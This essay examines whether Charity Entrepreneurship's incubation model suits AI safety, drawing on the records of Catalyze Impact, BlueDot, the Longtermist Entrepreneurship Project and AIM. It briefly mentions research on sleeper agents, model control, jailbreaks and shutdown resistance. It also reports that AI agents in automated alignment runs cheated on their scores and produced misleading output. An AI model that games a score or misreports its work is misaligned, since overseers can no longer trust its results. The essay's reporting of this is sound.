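The criticism also applies less to CE than to Catalyze, because CE's staff can deliberately pick neglected ideas, whereas Catalyze's plan depended on what applicants proposed. An AI safety incubator could do the same as CE, but only if its staff could recognise ideas that were both neglected and good.

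### The argument for a foundry

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project came to that conclusion in 2021. It ran from April 2020 to May 2021 with money from Open Philanthropy, and its three organisers, Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan, tried several ways of helping people start organisations, including some that would work on AI or preventing pandemics. They closed it mainly because two of them left for other things and the third didn't want to run it alone, though one also had doubts about its value. They thought one or more organisations should probably do this kind of work, but they were against both a single incubator for everything that might improve the long-run future and an imitation of Y Combinator.

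Y Combinator chooses among thousands of teams and gives the winners money and advice. The organisers had surveyed potential founders and knew of hundreds, compared with tens of thousands in the technology business. They counted fewer than 20 existing start-ups of the relevant kind, so there was little to choose from. A business can release a product and see whether anyone buys it, but someone with an idea for protecting the long-run future has to do research and try to forecast distant consequences. A start-up investor can lose only the investment, whereas a bad project in AI or biology might do as much harm as a good one does good.

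Some of this is out of date, since AI safety fellowships alone now train far more than a few hundred people a year. The difficulty of finding ideas has changed less.

The organisers were most enthusiastic about what they called a foundry, an incubator that specialises in one field, develops its own ideas and launches specific organisations to carry them out. AI safety was the first field on their list. They expected such a foundry to be very difficult to run, and perhaps hard to fund, but likely very valuable. They would have worried about a foundry whose staff had no experience in the field, and they doubted that they had the right background themselves.

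An incubator could presumably hire outside experts to judge its ideas. The organisers' strongest argument against this is that almost no idea is good in itself, because its value depends on who will carry it out. An expert can say whether a proposed line of research is interesting, but usually hasn't met the applicants. Only incubator staff, who have watched the applicants at work, can judge the idea and the founders together, and they have to understand the idea to do so. Catalyze's plan for an outside panel to assess researchers' proposals also separates the two judgments, although Catalyze's staff would at least have known the researchers.

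The same argument is a problem for the foundry, which is idea-first, like CE. The experts the organisers consulted could not name any top-priority ideas that were obviously worth pursuing, and mostly said that the best idea depended on who was available. When the organisers tried to match founders to 15 ready-made ideas, nearly all the attempts stalled before anyone assessed a candidate. CE finishes choosing its ideas before it recruits, but a foundry can't do that if ideas depend so much on people. It would have to start with a list of candidate ideas and revise it as it got to know the founders.

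One commenter proposed a version with more steps. Research organisations would generate ideas and roughly estimate their costs and benefits, and outside consultants would then check whether the remaining ideas were practical. The foundry would recruit one technical and one non-technical co-founder for each idea that passed, and funders would release money as the pair met short-term milestones. This would suit a product such as protective equipment, the commenter's example. Milestones are harder to set for research, because a group that honestly reports a failed experiment has done its job.

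### The objections, and the organisers' reply

The longest criticism of the retrospective came from a commenter called An1lam, who had worked out some of it with the blogger Applied Divinity Studies. An1lam thought the organisers had learned too little from entrepreneurs. The organisers had complained that only one to three dozen people had experience of both entrepreneurship and their causes, but An1lam argued that nobody would need an incubator if such people were plentiful. The founders of GiveWell and of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, had not founded similar organisations before, and Y Combinator began with a small pool of founders and helped to enlarge it. An1lam accepted that projects could do harm, but thought the organisers were using this to justify too much caution, when funders could aim for a set of projects that did good on balance. An1lam also suspected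 that the organisers valued skills such as strategic thinking and introspection because effective altruists already enjoyed using them, and wanted more people to try things and see what happened.

Leung agreed with much of this. She said the organisers had meant only that few people were ready to start a substantial organisation immediately, and that a foundry was one way to address this, by taking in less experienced people and developing them. She wanted founders to show they had thought about possible harm, but was happy to support a risky project if its expected value was still high and the founders had sensible ways to reduce the risk. She did not change her view on Y Combinator, arguing that people in these fields rarely have ideas they can put on the market and then expand, so they need a longer search and help from experts. Another commenter made the point less politely, saying that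 the movement didn't need another dozen donation apps. An1lam replied to Leung that they agreed much more than it had seemed.

Another comment argued that Y Combinator's early successes, such as Dropbox, are a poor guide for founders in AI and biology. Nobody was an expert on storing files online when Dropbox began, so its founders could become the experts by working on it. In AI and biology, experts already exist, and a beginner's mistakes may be harmful.

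Technical AI safety research falls somewhere between these cases. Founders need to understand machine learning, which takes years, but some subfields are so new that a capable researcher can reach the frontier fairly quickly. That suggests a foundry should require technical skill but not previous work in AI safety.

### AIM's own move towards specialisation

AIM is now testing part of the foundry idea on a different cause, animal welfare. *Why now might be the best time ever* (Alexander and Boddy, 2026) says AIM has long suspected that narrower rounds would produce more charities that lead their fields. For its animal round, AIM is rebuilding its research, recruitment, curriculum and mentoring around the cause, and has brought in Aaron Boddy of the Shrimp Welfare Project to help design and run the round. Its researchers compare problems by scale, the economics of solving them, the strength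 of the evidence, who would support or oppose a solution, and whether several plausible solutions already exist.

AIM has not become equally strict about founders. Alexander and Boddy tell applicants that they need no background in the animal movement, and that skills from business, science or policy are as useful as years inside it, "often more so". They argue that insiders share a small set of methods, and that outsiders notice what insiders have stopped considering. In this version, the people who run the incubator know the field and the founders may not. That could work for a founder who can learn about shrimp farming by visiting farms and talking to producers, but it is much less likely to work for one who would have to learn machine learning during the programme.

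In April 2026 AIM introduced a separate route into the programme. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Specialist Founder Track* explains that this route is for ideas that are likely to succeed only if the founders have a particular background, and lists two, campaigning for better foreign aid and for less salt in food. If governments and food companies will listen only to a specialist about salt, AI researchers will surely expect at least as much of the person who leads a laboratory. AIM expects to pair most of these specialists with a generalist, much as Catalyze planned to do, but it is open to letting one found alone or pairing two specialists.

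## What the attempts so far have produced

Each attempt to build something like CE for AI safety has copied part of the model. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project first trained founders without supplying ideas, and later offered ideas without training. Catalyze Impact kept the co-founder matching but let participants bring the ideas. BlueDot shortened the process to five days. AIM tried its own method on for-profit start-ups, which were new to it, and stopped after two rounds. The results are therefore evidence about parts of the model, and some parts did much better than others.

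### The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project had enough money. Open Philanthropy gave it $180,000 in February 2020 and $500,000 that September, and the Long-Term Future Fund, another effective altruist grant-maker, gave $200,000 for founders. When the project closed in May 2021, its organisers had spent about $300,000 and done the equivalent of a year's full-time work by two people. Most of the money meant for founders was unspent.

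The organisers first tried to find out who might take part. Two surveys in June 2020 received more than 250 replies from people who considered themselves current or possible founders, and personal contacts brought in about 100 more. Fewer than 25 respondents had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and longtermist work, meaning work on problems such as AI safety or pandemics that could affect humanity's long-run future. Respondents were interested in a database of ideas, a shared chat group and one-to-one coaching, but no programme clearly suited any one kind of person. They also complained about access to funding. In 40 longer interviews in early 2021, though, most people said money wasn't holding them back, and some hadn't known how to approach funders.

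In autumn 2020 the organisers ran a ten-week fellowship for ten people, who averaged 16 hours a week on it. The fellows arrived without a fixed idea and spent the time looking for one, with weekly coaching, group meetings and introductions to advisers. One dropped out. The other nine ended up as two pairs and five people working alone, and each of these seven groups could ask a panel of four judges for up to $100,000.

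Five groups applied, and the panel rejected two. It offered Josh Jacobson $53,000 for six months to study physical measures that protect people or make them more productive, such as cleaner air and preparations for nuclear war. It offered one team $30,000 for three months to explore ways to build the effective altruism movement, and it invited one person to apply for $16,000 towards a career change. Jacobson had accepted by the time the organisers wrote about it, and they expected the others to decline.

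That is a small return on roughly $80,000 and 1,300 hours of staff and advisers' time, and Jacobson's project wasn't AI research. The panel had more than $300,000 to give, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the result. The fellows were pleased with the programme, giving an average of 8 when asked how likely they were to recommend it. In hindsight, the organisers thought they had been too enthusiastic about the fellows and hadn't challenged them enough on the limits of what they knew.

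The fellowship compares very badly with CE, where about 95% of pitched projects get seed money, but this is weak evidence against CE's method. A CE participant works full time for about eight weeks, roughly twice the fellows' hours, and leaves with a partner and usually with an idea that CE's staff have already researched. Most fellows had neither. The organisers drew much the same lesson and said that another round should have longer hours, put co-founder matching first and perhaps start from ideas already checked by someone else. If anything, the fellowship suggests that the parts of CE's method the organisers left out were important.

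They tried the opposite in spring 2021. They took 15 ideas from a long list, most of them explained in anywhere from one sentence to a few paragraphs, and found a "patron" for each, a respected person willing to advise. Then they approached 50 possible founders. About 45 replied and 12 applied to lead a project, a strong response to a proposal to change jobs and carry out a stranger's idea. Apparently a fair number of people are willing to do this, which CE's model depends on.

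The project's ideas were its weak point. Only one reached the stage where its patron assessed candidates. Some patrons lost enthusiasm once they discussed the details. Several ideas turned out to need a research project before anyone could sensibly found an organisation, and the organisers concluded that others should wait for years. CE spends well over 1,000 hours on a round's ideas before it picks founders, while the project had spent very little time on its own. The organisers also couldn't promise founders continuing help, because they didn't know how long the project would last.

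Leung also coached three existing start-ups in the summer of 2020. The teams liked the sessions, but she concluded that they would have had the same discussions without her and could have found help elsewhere. She stopped coaching, and the organisers advised others to focus on starting organisations.

The organisers closed the project mainly for personal reasons, but they conceded that some or all of them might have stayed if the work had looked more promising. The project is weak evidence either way on whether CE's method suits technical AI safety research, because none of the three offers was for that kind of work.

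### Catalyze Impact's pilot

Catalyze Impact planned a full pilot costing $635,000 and said it would need at least $260,000 to attempt a reduced version. By the middle of 2024, it had raised about $130,000 and decided to go ahead with an adjusted programme anyway.

The participants worked together online in November and December 2024, mostly on joint projects that tested whether they would make good co-founders. Those who had found a partner then decided whether to commit to the next phase, and Catalyze Impact's staff decided whether the pair was ready. The founders spent January in London, working on their organisations with help from mentors. Catalyze had planned two months in London but offered only one. It advertised for technical people, generalists with experience of running things, and people with some of both, and asked everyone either to bring a preliminary research agenda or to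 join somebody who had one.

More than 200 people applied. After the online phase, 66% of respondents said the programme had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, and after London 85% said so. The rise may be partly because people who hadn't found a partner, or whom Catalyze hadn't invited to London, were presumably not in the second survey. Participants also estimated that the programme had brought their plans forward by about 11 months on average. Even half that would make three months of training worthwhile. But they were guessing how long their plans would have taken without the programme, and they may have been generous because they had just received three months of help.

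Catalyze Impact introduced eleven organisations from the pilot, which it had advertised as a programme for technical AI safety research organisations. The classification below shows how many fit that description, based on the founders' stated plans in early 2025.

| Organisation | Plan | Technical AI safety research? | Founders named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Test whether AI models can get round the safeguards on them | Yes | 2 |
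| Anchor Research | Test how AI agents behave when they run for days or weeks | Yes | 1 |
| Aintelope | Simulate agents with brain-like mechanisms for cooperation and caution | Yes | 2 |
| Lyra Research | Use AI agents to automate safety research | Partly | 1 |
| Unnamed company of Jacques Thibodeau | Build a platform of AI agents and tools for safety researchers | Partly | 1 |
| Luthien | Turn Redwood Research's methods for controlling untrusted models into usable software | Partly | 1 |
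| Live Theory | Develop research methods in which AI adapts theories and tools to each situation | Partly | 1 |
| TamperSec | Build a box that detects physical tampering with AI hardware | No, hardware security | 1 |
| Netholabs | Record the brains of mice in order to emulate brains in software | No, neuroscience | 3 |
| More Light | Protect insiders who speak up about AI companies | No | 1 |
| AI Leadership Collective | Run fellowships for safety-minded staff at AI companies | No | 2 |

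The incubator set out to produce research groups but mostly produced other kinds of organisations. Three of the eleven organisations planned to do the kind of research the programme was for, and four more planned to build tools or methods for it. One or two could reasonably be classified differently. Luthien, for example, does engineering meant to make AI systems safe to use, which on a generous reading counts as the intended research. More Light and AI Leadership Collective plainly fall outside that category. Projects outside it can still be good, and one commenter on the announcement called TamperSec's work the most important technical contribution anyone could currently make to AI governance.

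Ryan Kidd had half expected this. He was Catalyze's unpaid adviser and gave it $15,000 of its early funding as a regrantor, someone who distributes a donor's funds. He warned that there might not be enough senior research talent to produce many viable research organisations straight away, and recommended a small trial before anyone invested in a large programme. The pilot was that trial, and its result, three clear cases out of eleven, roughly fits his warning. The open call is another possible reason. Catalyze let founders choose their direction, and their projects ranged from mouse brains to lawsuits, so they couldn't criticise one another's research very closely.

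The founders column is more surprising. Co-founder matching was the centre of the programme, yet seven of the eleven organisations listed a single founder, whereas CE's charities almost always start with two. This is disappointing because co-founder matching seemed the part of CE's model most likely to work in any field. The programme's plan had asked for three in five participants to find somebody they still worked with four months later. Nine of the sixteen named founders (about 56%) had a partner, which is close to that target, but some of those pairs may have known each other beforehand, and the count leaves out participants who didn't end up with an organisation.

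Some of the organisations had also started before the programme did. TamperSec's founder had been working on it full time since September 2024, with support from several other funders and programmes. Netholabs was already planning its third animal research facility, which would be unusual for a company whose founders had met only two months earlier. Catalyze acted as an accelerator for these two, rather than an incubator.

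### What became of the eleven

In a progress report later in 2025, Catalyze Impact picked out three organisations as promising. Luthien had asked for $500,000 and received nearly $190,000 from Catalyze's network of seed donors within two months of starting. Coordinal Research, a merger of Lyra Research and Thibodeau's company, had received $110,000, while the two companies had asked for $500,000 between them. Wiser Human had asked for $400,000 and received $15,000, well below the $50,000 to $300,000 or so that Catalyze Impact had told prospective donors a team would need from the network.

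Catalyze Impact's fundraising target required four of the eleven organisations to raise more than $1 million each within a year. Luthien, the best funded of the three that Catalyze highlighted, had less than a fifth of that after its first couple of months, although its founder, Jai Dhyani, said soon afterwards that he had enough money to run for more than a year. When Catalyze advertised for new staff in September 2025, it repeated the number of organisations and the 11 months but gave no total for money raised or papers published. It has until early 2027 to meet its target of four papers at leading conferences. Aintelope alone had hoped to publish two or three by the end of 2025.

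Three of the eleven had changed course or merged by the time of the progress report. Cecilia Callas had co-founded AI Leadership Collective to run fellowships but was now working on an AI safety communications project, with seed funding and what she called a clear direction. Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau had merged their companies as Coordinal, and a year later Mehta wrote a frank account of how it failed.

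Ronak Mehta, a former machine-learning engineer and MATS graduate, had quit his job and applied to Catalyze in autumn 2024. For the application, he scored possible projects against several criteria, which led him to an idea he hadn't really considered, building a system to do safety research automatically. A researcher would describe an experiment, and AI agents would write the code, run it and return a report. He parted from his first co-founder in the programme at the end of January 2025 and teamed up with Thibodeau.

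Mehta and Thibodeau spent most of the first half of 2025 on grant applications, none of which succeeded, and on a demonstration that kept growing. In April they closed a $125,000 investment from a funder who had turned both of them down at their Catalyze pitches. They split in October. Mehta started again with somebody else in November, and that pair split in late January 2026.

He then made a last attempt on his own. In a month, at a cost of about $30,000 in computing, he raised his system's average score on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, from 0.547 to 1.624. A score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution, so this was a real technical achievement, though he thinks newer models have since matched or beaten it. The product did less well. A friend he showed the application to couldn't work out how to use it. In April, Coefficient Giving declined a request for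 $1 million, saying that Mehta didn't have enough research experience. By then AI companies had built many of the same features into their own tools.

Mehta told Catalyze in 2025 that he could not "imagine a scenario where Coordinal would exist without Catalyze". That makes Coordinal the best evidence that the programme caused an organisation to exist. But its founder may not have benefited. In 2026 Mehta wrote of his work on it, "Maybe no org at all would have been better", and suggested that independent funding with a loose affiliation would have spared him a lot of administration.

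The most relevant part of Mehta's account for anyone who wants to copy CE is that he had three co-founder splits in about a year. He blames himself for ignoring his instincts about co-founders and says the later two splits were right and should have come sooner. CE hopes to catch such problems by getting trial partners to disagree early. Catalyze also tested partnerships, so either its test was too short or no test would have caught the problem. Mehta also chose his idea before anyone in the programme had studied it, which an idea-first incubator would have prevented. It's less clear whether a CE-style study in 2024 would have shown how quickly the AI companies would build the same thing.

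Luthien and Wiser Human both had funding in 2025, and Wiser Human used material from the programme in applications for larger grants. Catalyze's reports don't cover what happened to the other six organisations. If the company behind two of the original entries is the only one that has closed, the failure rate is about the same as at CE, where a fifth to a quarter of charities close within two years. But that is the minimum rate, since not every small organisation's closure is announced.

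Catalyze was still hiring its second and third employees in September 2025. It planned to run several programmes a year from 2026, each aimed at a particular gap in the field, which would be closer to idea-first incubation than its pilot was.

### BlueDot's five days

In autumn 2025, BlueDot invited seven people to its London office for what they thought was an intensive version of its course on AI strategy. On the first day, the staff decided to run it as an incubator and aimed to find at least one pair of co-founders. The staff could tell almost at once that no two of the seven would start anything together.

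The organizers blamed their selection, since they had picked people who were individually sharp without considering whether any of them would work well together. The mix of technical people, policy people and generalists made for good discussion but left little time to examine any one plan in depth. The group's small size can't have helped, because most possible pairs in any group won't work well together, and seven people can form only 21 pairs, while the 20 people Catalyze had hoped for could have formed 190.

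BlueDot's incubator week produced six written plans, on subjects from data centre security to hidden guardrails in models. One participant had a first idea on Tuesday and a convincing pitch by Friday. Two others arrived wanting to sell AI agents and left with a plan to stop sleeper agents, which are models that behave well until something triggers hidden harmful behaviour. According to *Announcing incubator week v2*, BlueDot gave £50,000 to one company from the group, Exona, which prices the risks of AI models. Within about a month, Exona had raised more money and was hiring. That was quick, but a risk-pricing business is quite different from a research laboratory.

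BlueDot ran further rounds and changed the format, and its later results are the best that any of these programmes has published. It reports 50 past participants and more than $10 million in outside funding in *Incubator Week*, its page for applicants. The projects it lists are also much closer to technical research. Alumni are working on tests for models that seek power or resist shutdown, ways for people to supervise very capable systems, failures that appear when AI agents interact, and attacks that corrupt a model's training data. A fifth project, tracking undeclared computing power so that governments can verify a treaty, is technical work for AI governance.

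Unlike Catalyze, BlueDot gives a total with no breakdown, so the $10 million could have gone to twenty solid young organisations or to one company that investors favoured. BlueDot also doesn't say how many of the 50 founded something. Nobody can tell how much the five days contributed, because participants arrive with background in the field and may already have a partnership. BlueDot can also pay its own grants within two weeks of a successful pitch, and that speed may matter more than anything participants learn in a week.

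BlueDot has also stopped trying to match strangers. It now designs the week for people who bring a friend, colleague or early co-founder, with occasional exceptions for outstanding individuals, and tells people without a partner that they have probably already met the right one. CE's alumni, by contrast, say that meeting a partner through the programme was the most valuable part. Both may well be right, since CE has eight weeks and a large pool of applicants to choose from. But BlueDot's experience suggests that co-founder matching doesn't work in a shorter programme, which is roughly what Savoie had predicted about a "CE light".

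Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that houses more than 25 AI safety organisations, has moved further from CE's model. Its Founders Residency will take three to six teams for six months from January 2027, and accepts only founders who have settled on what to build and tested the plan with people who know the area. It has no curriculum and gives no grants of its own. Constellation says there is already plenty of support for people exploring ideas. The residency has no results yet, and neither does Talos Network, which is testing an incubation track for European AI policy organisations.

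### When AIM tried its own method on businesses

Catalyze and BlueDot were new to incubation, so their results may reflect inexperience as much as anything about AI safety. AIM already had incubation experience when it started Founding to Give in 2024 to help people found businesses, on condition that they pledged to give effective charities half of what they made from selling the business. According to *AIM's Founding to Give Program* (Baas and T.K., 2026), two rounds brought in over 3,000 applications, from which AIM chose 38 founders, who launched 24 start-ups. Some went on to well-known accelerators, including Y Combinator.

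In June 2026 AIM announced that it would not run another round. It had become more optimistic about businesses that do good directly, but thought the best versions of the programme would take it far from its non-profit work and need different models, founders and contacts from its own. It suggested that other people run narrow incubators for fields such as health care in India or faster clinical trials, where it expected participants to match up more easily and staff to know the right customers and investors. It also saw promise in a much larger programme in San Francisco for founders who want to get rich and give the money away. AIM kept only the ideas that would bring in some income but still need donations to get started, which it will handle through CE.

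The decision had more to do with AIM's lack of industry-specific knowledge and contacts for its founders than with cost or the quality of the founders. Jacintha Baas put direct costs at about £260,000 a round, or about £22,000 per start-up, and warned that an independent programme without AIM's staff and systems would probably pay more. AIM was impressed by its founders, many of whom had started companies before.

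AIM's attempt to incubate businesses is the closest thing to a controlled test of transfer, because the incubator stayed the same and the type of organisation changed. It's indirect evidence about AI safety, since a business has customers and a research group may have none. But technical AI safety research is at least as far from AIM's experience as health care in India, and AIM says it knows almost nothing about the field. Selection, vetting and a good reputation carried over to business without much trouble, but AIM concluded they weren't enough. The programme may also have had the same trouble pairing founders that Catalyze had. If each of the 38 founders joined one start-up, at least ten of the 24 start-ups had only one founder from the programme.

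### Small numbers and no comparison group

Suppose someone checked in 2027 how many of Catalyze's eleven organisations had become leaders in their field. Savoie estimated that about a third of CE's charities reach that level, compared with a tenth of comparable charities from elsewhere. If exactly two of the eleven had made it, that result would have a 16% chance at CE's rate and a 21% chance at the lower rate, so the check would barely help show which rate applied. With 50 organisations, the two rates would predict about 17 and 5 leaders, and the difference would be obvious. CE took about eight years to reach 50 organisations, and no AI safety incubator with a published record has come near that number.

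Most of the successes so far have also been in fundraising. Luthien raised $190,000 and BlueDot raised $10 million, which shows that donors or investors liked their plans, usually before there was any research to judge. Catalyze also listed Coordinal's $110,000 as a success, but Coordinal had closed about a year later.

None of the programmes has reported what happened to the applicants it rejected, so nobody can compare them with those it accepted. Founding to Give did ask its founders, before they started, how likely they were to found something within three years without the programme, and the median answer was between 65% and 75%. Baas concluded that the programme mostly sped up decisions people were already leaning towards and made them less risky. He thought its larger effect was on donations, because founders who would otherwise have given about a tenth of their proceeds pledged half.

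Some of Catalyze's founders had quit their jobs or started work before they arrived, so they may have had similar odds of starting an organisation without the programme. If so, seven or eight of the eleven organisations would have existed in some form anyway, and the programme would have added three or four more and saved the others several months. That might still be worth the money, given that the budget was far smaller than planned. But if the added organisations had the same mix of work as the eleven, only about one would clearly be doing technical safety research.

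## Choosing what to found without cost-effectiveness evidence

CE's staff can defend the ideas they choose with cost-effectiveness estimates. An idea-first AI safety incubator, which Catalyze's pilot was not, would need a substitute for those estimates. Working through one of CE's estimates helps show what the substitute would have to do.

### From a trial to a price

According to Charity Entrepreneurship (CE), smoke from small coal-fired brickworks in South Asia causes about 60,000 premature deaths a year. Owners have rebuilt many kilns to a cleaner "zigzag" design, but the workers often haven't learned to run them well. CE's *Training Coal-Fired Brick Producers to Cut Toxic Air and CO₂* describes a charity that would mainly teach them to stack the bricks correctly and feed the fire continuously.

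The idea relies mostly on one randomised trial of 276 kilns in Bangladesh. Brooks, Biswas and colleagues (2025) report in *Reducing emissions and air pollution from informal brick kilns* that 65% of the trained kilns adopted the practices, and that energy use fell by an average of 10.5% across all trained kilns, including those that didn't adopt them. About 20% of untrained kilns also adopted the practices, according to Down To Earth's *Bangladesh's brick kilns find a shockingly simple path to going green*. The training therefore led about 45% of kilns to adopt the practices, which implies an average energy saving of about 23% at those kilns (10.5% divided by 0.45). CE uses a similar figure, a 20% cut in emissions at kilns that adopt the practices, but warns that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5.6% to 34.2%.

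CE then estimates the health benefits of reducing smoke. It expects a charity that reaches 500 kilns a year to prevent 1,750 DALYs, or 3.5 per kiln. The trial measured fuel use and emissions but not illness, so this step depends on separate research into how fine particles harm people.

Training in the trial cost about $486 per treated kiln, so training for 500 kilns would cost $243,000, or $139 per DALY. Charity Entrepreneurship estimates $150 to $300 per DALY, which leaves some room for the charity's other costs. If the real effect on emissions is only 5.6%, that estimate rises to roughly $540 to $1,070.

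An outsider can also find an assumption that CE's summary doesn't state. CE expects the charity to save about 464 tonnes of carbon dioxide per kiln, whereas Brooks and colleagues measured 171 tonnes per kiln per year, so CE is probably counting nearly three years of savings from each training. If owners drop the practices after a year, averting a DALY costs nearly three times as much. Somebody could check whether they do by revisiting the kilns.

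### The same steps for an alignment proposal

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, suggest building a "rare-misalignment forecaster", a model that would predict new or rare kinds of misbehavior in AI models before they appear. Some of these are so new or rare that nobody has built a test for them, and a fault that hardly matters in a weak model might be dangerous in a stronger one. The forecaster would use information about how the next model is being trained, what it can do, and what went wrong in earlier versions. Researchers could train it to predict each past generation's failures from what people knew one generation earlier.

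The proposal is only a few sentences in a list of future work, but it is more concrete than many alignment ideas and includes a way to check results, so it is a fair test of CE's method.

CE starts with the size of the problem. Kiln smoke already kills people, and researchers can estimate how many. The forecaster is meant for failures that haven't happened yet, so there are no cases to count.

CE then looks for evidence that the solution works. Nobody has run a trial of the forecaster, and the closest substitute would be the historical test. Researchers could measure the share of a model's failures that the forecaster predicted and compare it with the share predicted by experts who had the same information. But any family of models has only a few generations, and the historical record includes only failures that somebody noticed, so a forecaster could do well on the test and still miss the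 kind of failure it was built for.

The kiln estimate also includes uptake of 65% with training and 20% without. To use the forecaster, an AI company would have to either share details of how it trains its models or run the forecaster itself, and then act on the warnings. No one has measured how likely that is.

The method fails completely at the conversion into a unit of benefit. A correct forecast does good only if the company then tests for the failure, finds it and fixes it, and if the failure would otherwise have caused harm. There is no data on the probability of any of these. There is also no agreed unit of benefit. Suppose the project costs $1 million and slightly reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. If it reduces the chance by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives on average, at $125 each. If it reduces the chance by one in a billion, it saves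 eight lives on average, at $125,000 each. First Embrace's newborn wards save a life for a few thousand dollars, which is much worse than the first figure and much better than the second. Nobody has evidence that favours one figure over the other.

CE's figures are uncertain too, but the kiln estimate varies by a factor of about six across the trial's whole range, while the estimate here varies by a factor of a thousand. CE first asks whether an idea beats a bar, and it can't answer that for the forecaster.

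Even good evidence that a safety tool works might not last. The kilns where a charity trains workers next year will be much like the ones in the trial, but a forecaster that works on today's AI models may not work on later ones with different training, and it is being built for those later models.

### What founders use the estimate for

Founders keep using CE's cost-effectiveness estimates after the programme ends. If CE used the estimates only to rank ideas, an AI safety incubator could perhaps rely on expert opinion instead.

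Cost-effectiveness gave Fortify Health's founders a reason to turn down a safer alternative to flour. In Savoie's account, it was also the reason GiveWell supported them. Without that support, founders who made the same choice might have run out of money.

The kiln estimate could guide founders in the same way, because it breaks the result into parts they can monitor. If only 30% of trained kilns adopt the practices, when 20% would have done so anyway, founders are getting less than a quarter of the expected benefit and should change the training or the region. They can also use the trial to decide what to leave out, since training that also promoted incentives produced no more uptake (64%) than the plain version (66%).

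Ronak Mehta had no comparable figure at Coordinal that he could have used to decide when to stop adding to his demonstration. His RE-Bench score measured how well the system did research tasks, but not whether anyone could use it.

Estimates also let outsiders check the work later. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Treating Depression with Guided Digital Self-help Programs* describes one of CE's ideas for September 2026, which is to send people short self-help modules over WhatsApp, with brief calls from trained lay counsellors. Five randomised trials support the method. CE expects it to prevent 0.14 DALYs per person, or 14,000 a year for 100,000 people, at about $97 per DALY (about $14 a person). CE says the trials had high dropout, relied on participants' own reports and followed people only briefly.

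Kaya Guides, an earlier AIM charity, already runs a programme like this in India. In its pilot with 103 people, the estimated effect on depression was 0.54 standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers compare studies with different scales. That is probably too high, because the pilot had no control group. A randomised trial of the same method with 680 people found 0.71. Comparing the two figures shows that the charity is roughly on course, or at least isn't doing better than the evidence predicts. A donor to an alignment group has no prediction to compare its results with.

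### Money, papers, citations and users

The commenter who doubted that Catalyze would produce the right organisations also thought that people in AI safety almost never get true feedback on the most important kinds of progress. Programmes therefore use proxies, which are measurable things they hope will track what they care about. Everyone else uses the obvious proxies, so these help a project get funded but push it towards work that others are already doing. The commenter suggested using several less obvious proxies, but pointed out that if one person invents them all, they will share that person's misunderstandings.

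Money raised is the easiest measure to count, but AI safety funders also lack good feedback and so judge by proxies. According to Savoie, even charity funders, who have far more evidence, often miss the best work. Money raised is still worth tracking because an organisation can't survive without it, but it is only a weak measure of value.

Papers are a more direct measure of the research. Catalyze chose a paper at a leading conference as one of its targets. Such a paper has passed review by people who know the field, but they judge whether the work is new and sound, and a paper can be both without making any AI system safer. Counting papers is also becoming less useful as they become easier to produce. In the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, AI agents wrote 1,601 short papers, one for each method they wanted to try. The papers had references and a full account of the training, but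 few of the methods would matter to anyone.

Citations depend on other researchers finding a paper useful, which is harder to fake. But citations take years to build up, and an incubator has to decide within months whom to support. They also favour popular subjects, because someone who works on a neglected problem has few colleagues to cite them. This is a serious fault for an incubator that is supposed to look for neglected problems.

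Use by AI companies is the best of the usual measures. A company that adopts a test or a training method has spent staff time on it and tried it on real systems. Chen and colleagues' work depended on public tests that other researchers had built, such as MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into helping with something harmful), so those researchers can point to a definite use. But companies adopt what helps with their present models, so work on problems that don't exist yet will score zero on this measure, perhaps for years.

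Chasing a single proxy hard is worse than watching several. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports three cases in which researchers gave AI agents an alignment question and a score to improve. The agents sometimes cheated blatantly and often missed the point of the question behind the score. Their output was also so long and full of jargon that the researchers often got a wrong impression from reading it. People are less literal than AI agents, but a new research group that must raise money within a year has much the same reason to chase a proxy.

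### How AIM ranks ideas without trials

Supporters of an idea-first incubator for AI safety can reply that AIM already recommends ideas with thin evidence. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Introducing our newest recommended ideas* includes several such ideas among the recommendations for early 2026.

One is a charity that would train and support local groups that monitor air pollution and campaign about it. The evidence that publishing air pollution data makes the air cleaner comes from one randomised trial, one large non-randomised study, and some case studies. The evidence that the local groups need a charity's help is mostly expert opinion. CE's researchers estimated $35 per DALY, "with very high uncertainty". That makes it look four to nine times as cost-effective as the kiln charity, which has much better evidence. Ranking ideas by these estimates alone would favour the charity with weaker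 evidence, which is presumably one reason CE puts quality of evidence ahead of expected value once an idea has passed its bar.

Another charity would persuade supermarkets to commit to selling 60% plant protein and 40% animal protein by 2040. CE calls the evidence "relatively weak, but promising". It comes mostly from the Netherlands, where 13 supermarket chains have made a similar promise for 2030. Their plant share rose from 40.9% to 42.2% in the first year, and at that rate they would need almost 14 more years to reach 60%. CE estimates that success in Australia would prevent up to 177 suffering-adjusted days per dollar, compared with the round's threshold of 8. This unit for comparing harms to animals depends on judgements that many people would dispute, such as how a day of a hen's pain compares with a day of a fish's. AIM still uses it because it lets staff compare ideas and lets critics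 see which judgement they disagree with.

Charity Entrepreneurship has combined several methods when it had less evidence. For *Health and Development Policy*, its researchers sorted 256 ideas using expert opinion, arguments for and against, cost-effectiveness, and a weighted factor model, which scores each idea on several criteria, weights the scores by importance, and adds them up. Gathering expert opinion took the longest. Ambitious Impact also trains its researchers in forecasting, which doesn't require trials.

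AI safety could use all these methods, but with less evidence. CE's policy ideas usually involve guessing whether a charity can change a policy, but there is evidence about what the change would do. For example, nobody knows whether a charity can persuade Indonesia to cut salt, but researchers have some idea how that would affect people's health. In alignment, it is the final effect that lacks evidence. A weighted factor model can't supply that evidence, because it only organises people's opinions. Mehta used something like one to choose Coordinal's project. An incubator could also start from funders' lists of research they want, but those lists are expert opinion too.

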